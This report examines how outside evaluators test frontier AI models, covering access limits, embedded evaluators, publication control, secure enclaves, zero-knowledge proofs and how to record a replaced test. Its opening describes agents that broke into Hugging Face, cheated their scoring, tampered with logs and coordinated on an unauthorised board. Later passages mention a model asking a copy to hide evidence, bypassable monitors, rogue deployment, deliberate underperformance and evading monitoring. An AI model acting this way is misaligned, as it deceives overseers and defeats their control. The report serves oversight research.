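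One well-documented on-site inquiry examined an incident rather than a planned test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The original plan was for two days. According to a passage from the report quoted on LessWrong, OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run further experiments because the dataset had limitations.

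The investigators reconstructed much of what happened. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unauthorised message board.

The investigators' account covers only the period they were allowed to study. Greenblatt writes that OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same dates. Redwood Research's version of the report lists a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune refers readers to OpenAI's own report for the days that followed, including OpenAI's response. A LessWrong commenter objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts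 using AI models, including the one responsible for some of the misbehaviour. That would be a serious weakness if the model tended to protect itself.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since gone further, asking for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

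### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, with access to internal systems and staff. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent several weeks at Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), the researcher, David Rein, found that AI agents had broad permissions, some cloud jobs ran outside the company's monitoring, and the monitors were trivial to bypass. He also found that the models were too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage.

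The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. For example, some cloud jobs escape monitoring, but a reviewer who read only the monitoring policy would probably assume it covered them.

Rein's work took place around the same time as a wider pilot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR could hardly have assessed this from public products, because the question concerned unreleased models and the companies' own controls.

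An evaluator embedded at the developer in the example could run the chemistry and biology test, compare the result with the developer's internal results, and ask the people who built the helpful-only model whether it had done better elsewhere. The developer would still control the evaluator's permissions and how long they stayed. An evaluator who works beside the same colleagues for months may also become reluctant to criticise them.

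In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. How much this adds will depend on who selects the evaluators, whether they decide what to examine, and what they may publish. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and a second round of risk assessment from August to October. METR labels the Opus evaluation a "partnership", but it also uses that label for work with developers dating back to 2023, so the label does not show that anyone was embedded.

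### What records of use can add

After a model is released, evaluators can also consider what has happened in real use. METR has done this in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of catastrophic sabotage. But it found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak and noted minor misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

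METR relied on such evidence even more in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 49%. Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.

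Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model had reached the threshold, but METR (2026) pointed out in its original review that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from correspondence with Anthropic and could not have found it in the published summary.

METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of science.

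This kind of silence is informative only if a dangerous ability would probably have become visible. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and that no credible report would ever appear if it didn't. If the ability would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, silence lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 2%. If it would have had only a 10% chance, silence lowers the estimate to about 18%.

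Automating a whole field of research would be hard to miss, so the first figure may be reasonable for METR's question. The second figure fits the chemistry and biology example better. Few people try to build chemical or biological weapons, those who do hide it, and most of them will encounter the product's safeguards first. A year without known incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge.

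The developer's internal records can fill part of this gap if its monitoring works. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice a gap in a classifier for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and it revised its earlier assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk. Any incident during those months that only this classifier could have caught would be missing from the records. METR has recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on models with known bad behaviour, or on incidents found by other means.

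A long list of incidents can reassure evaluators. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI shared internal incidents that included attempts by the model to have another copy conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from OpenAI having detected and reported them, because worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. It added that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer problems, since they could have learned to evade the monitoring. Distinguishing such evasion from a real improvement would require deep access to the company's systems.

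### Who decides what the public learns?

Critics object that the developer chooses what outsiders see. OpenAI set the limits of the gpt-oss review and the dates of the Hugging Face investigation. A developer can also choose to have no outside review. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but did not.

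Evaluators have found partial remedies. They can make it harder for a developer to leave things out by sending their own questions and interviewing staff. For the 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic showed METR the text before and after redaction and asked it to comment publicly on the cuts. METR thought the cuts were reasonable and identified the only ones that mattered to its assessment. In 2026, METR published separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised arguments to show readers what the company had changed in response to criticism. METR and Redwood stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions about Hugging Face, except where noted. Such a statement covers only what the investigators saw, so the developer could still have held something back.

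The second objection is that an assessor who expects further contracts from a developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or with credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result, but this doesn't remove the incentive to keep the client happy. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on developers for access. They give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its research and engineering.

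The developer's control over publication is the most serious of these problems. OpenAI's November 2025 post includes excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Under one contract, assessors may use their work in non-commercial research and publications only if OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. Any model that is not yet public, including its versions and snapshots, is confidential, as are its outputs and any work the assessor created by using it. The contract's terms are confidential too, so an assessor may need permission even to explain the conditions it worked under.

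Another excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial results from a generally available version without this approval. It also ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

For the chemistry and biology test, an evaluator who queries the public model learns less but may be free under these terms to publish the findings. Testing the helpful-only version could answer the original question, but OpenAI would probably never release that version, so the evaluator might need written approval to publish even the score.

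OpenAI appears to have used these rights sparingly when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had the legal power to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, but METR had an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential material. METR reports that the review changed no conclusions. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

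In the gpt-oss case, OpenAI required METR to make one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's criteria for dangerous capability, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because the draft was confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed evidence about the only high-urgency recommendation that METR did not count as fully implemented.

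Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's May 2026 review. It made no redactions, and it allowed METR to say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. Developers had less power over the Frontier Risk Report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR wants future agreements to limit developers to redacting sensitive information.

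An evaluator in the example should settle these terms before looking at any results. At a minimum, it should have the right to announce that the review is taking place, publish its overall conclusion, and state whether the developer removed anything important. Under these terms, the developer could keep instructions for making a weapon secret but could not control whether the public learns that its model can write them.

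## Can a test be run without showing the evaluator the model?

Evaluators who watch a test at the developer's office still cannot tell whether the weights on the machine belong to the model on sale, and the developer's staff can see the questions. Some technical methods reduce how much each side must trust the other. They aim to run the prescribed test, or something close to it, on the model on sale while hiding the weights from the evaluator and, if necessary, the questions from the developer.

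| Method | What the evaluator receives | Can the developer see the questions? | Evidence of which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interface | Answers and selected internal values | Yes | The developer's word |
| Secure enclave | A score | No | A signature from the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A score | Yes | A mathematical proof |

### Restricted interfaces

With a restricted interface, the model stays on the developer's servers, and evaluators can make requests that ordinary customers cannot. They might ask for log-probabilities, a particular layer's activations, or to have a copy of the model fine-tuned on their own examples. The developer's software does the computation and returns the result without the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, because evaluators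 can run any process on the model without copying its weights.

The tests evaluators can run depend on the kinds of requests they can make. For example, evaluators who can read and change activations can add a pattern associated with caution and measure how the model's answers shift. Access to gradients can help evaluators find hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

Fine-tuning is the most useful option for the chemistry and biology test if the developer has no helpful-only model or won't share one. The evaluator would upload examples of a model answering requests instead of refusing them, and the developer's servers would use these to train a private copy of the developer's model. The evaluator would put the expert questions to that copy, and the developer would delete it afterwards. The developer would also have to exempt the examples and the answers from its filters.

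Besides revealing details of a model's design, such requests carry other security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven risks of giving evaluators access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
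- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation ends

Google, which would have to grant this kind of access to its own models, supported the work. Some of the risks have simple fixes, such as accounts that expire when the test ends.

Of the three methods, developers could offer only restricted interfaces on their largest models today, because they already serve those models through APIs. Doing so would mainly take staff time and ordinary computing. However, the evaluator has to trust that the answers and internal values came from the right model, and has only statistical identity checks to test this.

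### How a secure enclave runs a test

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change what is inside. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the software the enclave is running. Evaluators who rely on this statement have to trust the hardware maker to be honest, whereas the developer attestations discussed earlier require them to trust the developer.

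Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a test that works as follows:

1. The auditor agrees the test code and questions with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that covers both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted code and questions.
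4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a second statement linking the score to hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

The auditor never receives the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to answer them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and ran three benchmarks with 500 prompts each. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and reduced its weights to four bits each to fit the available memory. The enclave ran on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models.

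The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its price table shows that this figure applies to an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU price of $0.12. A single test would still be cheap. If the chemistry and biology test had 100 questions, with ten runs per question and 500 tokens per answer, running it on the prototype would take about three days and cost $29.

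Model size is a bigger problem. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9% on the GPU, partly because it could handle longer inputs. In a test for dangerous knowledge, compression could lower a model's score below the danger level. Schnabl and colleagues expect that suitable GPUs could cut the extra cost to about five times that of normal use and run the uncompressed model. When they wrote, an enclave could not span several GPUs, so it could not hold the largest models.

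OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, had already used enclaves for AI evaluation in 2023. Schnabl and colleagues say that this work lacked generality and reproducibility. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

Marking is harder in an enclave. The prototype ran benchmarks that software can score, but specialists have to mark the chemistry and biology answers. Either the enclave would need to release the answers to them, which the developer may consider too dangerous, or a second model inside the enclave would need to do the marking. Specialists could check its marking beforehand on answers from other models.

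### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves are only as trustworthy as the hardware they run on. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on commercial designs that exploited patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts (signals that make a processor stop what it is doing) and flaws in how a computer assigns memory addresses. The signed statement identifies the firmware and software, so users can reject versions with known flaws, but this does not protect them against unreported flaws.

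Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a score harder to forge, because an attacker would have to break every design. But it would also make the model's weights or the test questions easier to steal, because breaking any one design could expose them. A developer worried about theft and an evaluator worried about forgery may therefore disagree about how many designs to use.

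### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, so the evaluator does not have to trust any hardware. For an AI test, the secret numbers are the model's weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe the process:

1. The developer converts the model into a set of equations and publishes a hash of its weights.
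2. It runs the test questions through the model and saves the answers.
3. For each answer, it generates a proof that a model with that hash produced it.
4. It publishes these proofs, or combines them into one proof of the overall score that keeps the individual answers private.

The developer does the calculation, so it has to see the questions. The evaluator can reduce the risk of cheating by keeping them secret until the developer has published the hash. The developer then cannot retrain the model on the questions without changing the hash.

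South and colleagues applied the method to several kinds of model. The slowest was a language model with only 250,000 parameters (weights), for which proving a single step took 46 minutes. This system needs a separate proof for every token a language model generates, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 16 days unless the developer generated the proofs in parallel.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended proofs to training. The developer commits to its training data, proves that it trained the model on that data, and proves the answer to a question about the data or the weights. An evaluator could use this to check a developer's claim that it excluded a list of virology papers from the training data. The system does reveal the model's architecture. The cheapest audits cost $10 for a small recommender system and $108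 for an image classifier. Both models are far simpler than a large language model.

### Proofs for larger models

Until recently, proofs for language models took a great deal of computation. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that zkGPT, a system for models the size of GPT-2, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the same machine could generate in less than a tenth of a second. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured another system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and described the costs as "orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability".

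On 2 November, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system for models with about 30 billion parameters.

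| System | Source of the figure | Model size | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token |
| zkLLM | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| VerInf | Infobae | 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Help Net Security | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
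| Sable | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

These systems ran on different hardware and did not all prove the same thing, so the times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve still needs about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text. That is probably too much computation for every customer request, but not for a test. If each of the 100 chemistry and biology questions, together with its answer, fitted into 1,024 tokens, one GPU could generate the proofs in about 16 minutes. The evaluator could check them in about half an hour without a GPU.

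The 1,024-token limit rules out many tests of the most capable models, because neither long written reasoning nor a test as long as Zero Energy would fit. FlashProve also requires a model that uses only part of its network for each token.

FlashProve is also limited to proving what the model does when it always picks the most likely token. Ten runs of the same question would therefore give the same answer, and the evaluator could miss a dangerous answer that the model gives only occasionally. By default, each proof covers one token. An optional setting covers a whole answer but applies a looser standard to each token. Solberg points out that a shortened answer would still pass the check. A developer could therefore cut an answer off just before the dangerous part.

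Sable covers the whole answer, including where it stops, and supports random sampling from a seed that the developer does not choose. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 1,000 answers of that length would cost $64. But Sable does not fully hide the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights and recommends the current version only for open-weight models.

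FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team verified the protocol's security using Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. The verification does not cover the faster software that evaluators would normally use to check FlashProve's proofs, although that software agreed with the verified version in every test.

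*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that requires much less computation than a full proof. The developer commits to all the values the model computes, and the client inspects only a sample of them. This takes milliseconds, but it gives a weaker guarantee and exposes some of the weights.

### Linking the tested model to the public one

A proven score applies to the public product only if the product uses the same model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, customers also connect to an enclave, which loads a model only if its hash matches that of the tested model. This would require the developer to run its public service in enclaves.

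A developer could publish a fingerprint of each model it releases, and customers could challenge it to provide a zero-knowledge proof that a particular answer came from that model. South and colleagues suggest challenging a random sample of answers to save money. As with the 300 clean runs earlier, 300 random challenges would probably catch a developer that secretly used another model for 1% of requests.

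However, an honest developer could fail these challenges. FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's team compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version of the same model, and none matched that version's preferred token at every position.

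The developer could solve this by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg did this with a 32-billion-parameter model. It generated text about as fast as a common compressed version when serving one user, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 users. It was less accurate, though, and its most likely next token matched the original model's at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text.

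For the chemistry and biology test, a helpful-only model and the public one have different hashes, so the evaluator also needs evidence that one model came from the other.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can compress a model and link the two versions by signing a statement with the hashes of both. They suggest that the same step could cover fine-tuning. An enclave could then train the public model to stop refusing requests and sign a statement linking the public model to the fine-tuned version. But their prototype does not test this.

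### A valid score from a bad test

South and colleagues write that a proof of an evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the developer loads the public model instead of the helpful-only version, an enclave will sign a low score caused by refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The signature will also be valid if the model underperforms on purpose or the questions are too easy.

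Keeping the answers secret makes these problems harder to notice. METR could see how much cheating affected its GPT-5.6 Sol results only because it had the transcripts. Evaluators don't get transcripts from an enclave that releases only an overall score, but they could write the test code to report refusals, wrong answers and technical errors separately. If the model refused 60 of the 100 questions in the chemistry and biology test, they would know that the developer had loaded the wrong version. The developer might also agree to release a random sample of answers, with the dangerous details removed.

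### Would developers agree?

Each of these methods requires the developer to load the model, publish its hash or build the interface. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use FlashProve. Ticong notes that FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research project.

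Still, these methods weaken one of the better arguments for refusing a test, which is that an outsider could misuse a helpful-only model. An evaluator who receives only a score from an enclave never gets to use the model. The developer could still object that the largest models do not fit in an enclave, in which case the evaluator could propose a restricted interface on the developer's own servers. If the developer objects that adapting the model would delay its release, the evaluator could ask to run the test after release.

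## How should the departure and the substitute evidence be documented?

An evaluator who replaces a prescribed test has to leave a record that lets other people judge the decision. In auditing, paragraph 12 of International Standard on Auditing 230 requires an auditor who departs from a requirement to document the reasons and how the alternative procedures achieve the requirement's aim.

Readers need to know both why the prescribed test was not run and what the evaluator did instead. If the evaluator in the chemistry and biology example writes only that the developer refused to supply a helpful-only model, readers don't learn whether the evaluator found another way to measure the model's knowledge. If it writes only that it put the questions to the public model, readers don't learn whether it tried to get a more suitable model, or that the developer could have made the prescribed test possible.

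### What auditors write down

Paragraph 12 applies when an auditor judges it necessary to depart from a requirement. It fits less well when a developer refuses a test, because the evaluator would have run the test if allowed. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, has replaced the paragraph with one for cases where "factors outside the auditor's control" prevent an essential procedure. Under the replacement, the auditor must document the circumstances, the reasons, and how the alternative procedures achieve the objectives of the requirement.

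Both versions assume that the alternative works. In the example it works only partly, because the public model's refusals leave most of the question unanswered. Under a separate rule, repeated in IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for public-sector auditors, auditors must document any failure to achieve an objective. An AI evaluator can follow both rules by recording which part of the aim the substitute covers and listing the rest as unmet.

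The Australian standard also requires the file to contain enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the auditors did, what they found and which judgements they made. The file has to record who did the work, who reviewed it and when. It also has to show when the auditors discussed significant matters with management, and with whom. For the chemistry and biology test, the equivalent of the experienced auditor would be a biosecurity specialist at another organisation.

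AI evaluators should document why a requirement is irrelevant, even though Australian auditors do not have to, according to the AUASB's explanatory material. If a plan calls for a helpful-only model "if one exists" and the developer never made one, an evaluator following the auditing rule could leave the matter out. Readers would then be unable to tell whether the model did not exist or the developer had withheld it.

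### Registering the plan in advance

The record also has to show what the evaluator originally intended, because it is easy to present a departure as the plan once the results are in. Researchers in medicine and psychology guard against this with pre-registration. They file their methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, adapt the practice to AI evaluations in a protocol with six phases:

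1. Set the goals, and list known constraints, risks and contingencies.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write the project plan and register it, publicly or privately.
4. Collect the data, and document any change that pilot runs make necessary.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, and file a final report that explains every deviation from the registered plan.

The protocol does not forbid deviations. Carro and colleagues call them completely acceptable if the evaluator can explain them clearly.

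In the first phase, the evaluator states the project's purpose separately from its technical objectives. For the chemistry and biology test, the purpose is to find out whether the model could seriously help someone build a weapon, and the technical objective is to get a score from the helpful-only version. If the developer refuses access, the evaluator has to change the objective but should keep the same purpose. The protocol lets a team return to the first phase and rethink its goals if it cannot find a suitable benchmark. This is sensible in research, but an evaluator with a prescribed test could use it to drop a question that the developer has made hard to answer. Keeping the original plan on file would at least let readers see that the question had been dropped.

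Registration also makes it harder to choose a substitute by its result. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each of three substitute procedures has an independent 60% chance of revealing it. An evaluator who commits to one procedure in advance will miss the ability 40% of the time. An evaluator who runs all three and publishes only the most reassuring result will fail to report it 78% of the time, because only one of the three has to miss it. If the evaluator publishes all three results, the chance that none of them reveals the ability is about 6%.

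A time stamp proves when evaluators filed the plan, but not whether they already had results. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages evaluators from filing a plan after they have results, because reviewers may ask for changes that can't be made once a study is finished.

They also warn that the protocol is poorly suited to very short timelines and most valuable when the results will serve as evidence in audits or high-stakes decisions. Evaluators who get a week with a model before its release are in both situations, so their best option is to do the paperwork before the week begins. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes preregistration as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before starting to set up the model.

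### Limits known beforehand and limits that appear midway

If the evaluator knows about an access limit from the start, the registered plan should contain the prescribed test, the reason it cannot be run, the substitute and the scoring rule. The plan can also include a fallback, such as a date by which the developer must supply the helpful-only model and the procedure the evaluator will use if the developer misses that date. The evaluator then chooses the substitute before seeing its results.

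A limit that appears midway is harder to document fairly, because the evaluator has already seen some results, and the developer may have seen them too. Such interruptions do happen. In 2026, for instance, AISI stopped a series of cyber evaluations after models had gone beyond the permitted scope. An evaluator in this position should:

1. write down when access ended, how many runs were complete, and who had seen the results
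2. leave the registered plan as it is, and add a dated amendment that describes the substitute before running it
3. report the unfinished test and the substitute separately.

The record should state who had seen the results before the withdrawal, because a developer that withdraws a model after poor results on the first day may have a different motive from one that withdraws it after a security alert.

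The evaluator can make an interruption less damaging by registering a random order for the questions. Suppose the developer withdraws the helpful-only model after it has answered 40 of the 100 questions, 26 of them correctly. If the order was random, the evaluator can estimate a score of 65% on the full set, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the evaluator began with the easiest questions, they can infer little from that 65% about the other 60 questions.

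### What AI reporting guidance covers

AI evaluators have some reporting guidance of their own, although most of it concerns tests that were run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The international network's July 2026 guidance covers automated tests of any subject, and UK AISI describes it as the network's first best-practice document.

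| Subject | McCaslin and colleagues | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version or versions | Version, provider and any known details of how the provider runs it |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test, and any adaptations to elicitation | On or off, with a reason; any attempts to bypass them, and the effect |
| Elicitation | Techniques, in sufficient detail | Settings tried, settings dropped and the reason for the final choice |
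| Access | Time allowed for interpreting results before release | No item on what the developer withheld |
| Advance planning | Results that would disprove the conclusions, and whether the developer pre-registered them | Preregistration as best practice |
| Tests not run | No item | No item, though evaluators should acknowledge aspects of the subject that they exclude |

An evaluator could complete every item in either column for the public model without mentioning that the plan called for a helpful-only one, though an attentive reader would find a clue in the entry on safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that some model reports give results only for versions with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

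Under the part of their standard on human baselines, a report that does not compare the model with people should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer an alternative comparison point. The same rule would work for a missing model version or a missing test.

Developers need to explain even the changes that improve a test. For its o3 model, OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a result more valuable, but point out that outsiders can only understand them if the developer documents them well. A reader who didn't know about the change could compare the new score with scores on the original and wrongly conclude that the model was weak.

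The US government's guidance is less settled. NIST announced a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST had probably not finalised it by July, because the international network's guidance still linked to the initial public draft. Any final version would be voluntary, so it would bind an evaluator only if a contract required it.

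The EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring developers to explain missing evidence, since a developer that uses no external evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office. But that duty concerns who did the testing, and a developer would formally meet it by using an external evaluator who could only query the public product.

Few studies have measured how well anyone follows reporting rules. Carro and colleagues cite a review by Reuel and colleagues (2024), who found that 17 of 24 benchmarks came without easy-to-run scripts for reproducing the published results. This is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because it concerns people who publish benchmarks. Carro and colleagues also looked at recent reports from the largest developers and found very limited information about why the developers chose particular tests or whether they had run others without reporting them.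 If developers rarely disclose that they left tests out of a report, readers cannot assume that they will disclose which tests they did not run.

### A specimen record

The following illustrative record for the chemistry and biology example uses an invented developer, client, dates and results. The last column shows how much of each entry would appear in a public summary.

| Field | Entry | Public summary |
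|---|---|---|
| Prescribed test | Put 100 expert-written questions, ten times each, to the helpful-only version of Model M with its filters off. Specialists mark the answers. | Everything except the questions |
| Aim | Find out whether the model has enough knowledge to give serious help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. The plan sets the danger level at 50% correct. | In full |
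| Requirements not met | Helpful-only version; filters off. | In full |
| Cause | The developer has a helpful-only version but will not share it, and cites the risk of theft. | In full |
| Evidence of the cause | Email from the developer's head of policy, 9 March. The evaluator has not verified the security concern. | Date and type of evidence |
| Attempts to obtain access | 2 March: request naming the version, filters, number of queries and a reply date. 9 March: refusal. 10 March: offer to run the test at the developer's office, copied to the executive responsible for risk. 16 March: refusal. 17 March: application under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code. 24 March: refusal. 25 March: letter to the board's risk committee. 1 April: no reply. | Dates and outcomes, without names |
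| Substitute A | The same questions, ten times each, through the public API, 6–9 April. By the most common outcome for each question, the model refused 60 and answered 40, of which 30 were correct. | Totals only |
| What A cannot show | How the model would answer the 60 questions that it refused. Its ability could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, or higher if it gave wrong answers on purpose. | In full |
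| Substitute B | Prediction from eight earlier models, based on a test of ordinary biology: 36%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 46%. | In full |
| What B cannot show | Whether Model M follows the pattern of the earlier models. | In full |
| Substitute C | Written statement from the developer, 3 April, that the helpful-only version scored below 50% on an internal test. | In full, with the developer's consent |
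| What C cannot show | Whether the internal questions were as hard, how well the developer elicited the answers, or whether the statement is true. | In full |
| Approval | The client's chief risk officer, who will rely on the result, approved the departure on 2 April, before any scored run. The developer had no vote. | Role and date |
| Effect on the conclusion | The aim is unmet. The evaluator cannot conclude that the model is below the danger level. | In full |
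| What would reopen the question | Access to the helpful-only version; a new release of the model; a reliable way past its refusals; a credible report of misuse. Otherwise, the evaluator reviews the record on 1 October. | In full |
| Supporting files | Registered plan of 1 March and amendment of 2 April; complete logs; version of the test code; answers to identity-check prompts from the first and last day; names of the testers, markers and reviewer. | List of files |

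The entry on attempts to obtain access is the longest because it shows whether the developer refused the test or the evaluator gave up on it. Later evaluators can also see from it that the developer rejected even a test at its own office, so repeating that offer would probably waste time.

Separate entries for what each substitute cannot show keep each weakness visible. Substitutes B and C both suggest a score below 50%, and a hurried reader might count them as two confirmations. However, the evaluator has not checked B's assumption that the new model resembles its predecessors or C's assumption that the developer is honest and competent.

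Sometimes the evidence conflicts. If the developer had stated that the helpful-only version scored 20% on these same questions, that score would be hard to reconcile with the public version's 30 correct answers. Under the Australian standard, an auditor who finds information inconsistent with the final conclusion on a significant matter must document how they dealt with it. Here, the evaluator might find that the developer had marked the answers more strictly or tested an older version.

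The logs should let someone reconstruct the result without the evaluator's help. The international network recommends keeping every input and output, including those of any AI model that graded the answers. It also advises tagging each run with its purpose so readers can separate trial runs from the scored test. Without these tags, an evaluator could relabel a scored run with an embarrassing result as a trial.

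Auditors close the file soon after signing their report. Under the Australian standard, they may not then discard anything until the retention period ends. They can add material, but must record who added it, when and why. If the developer in the specimen supplied its helpful-only model in June, the evaluator would add the new test, its result and its effect on the original conclusion, and leave the April entries unchanged.

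### Publishing the record without publishing the hazard

Publishing the full record for this test would be dangerous because it contains expert questions about weapons, some correct answers, and perhaps prompts that got past the model's refusals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators withhold sensitive details where sharing them could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of the evaluation. The concern about validity would apply even to harmless questions, because a developer could train its next model on them.

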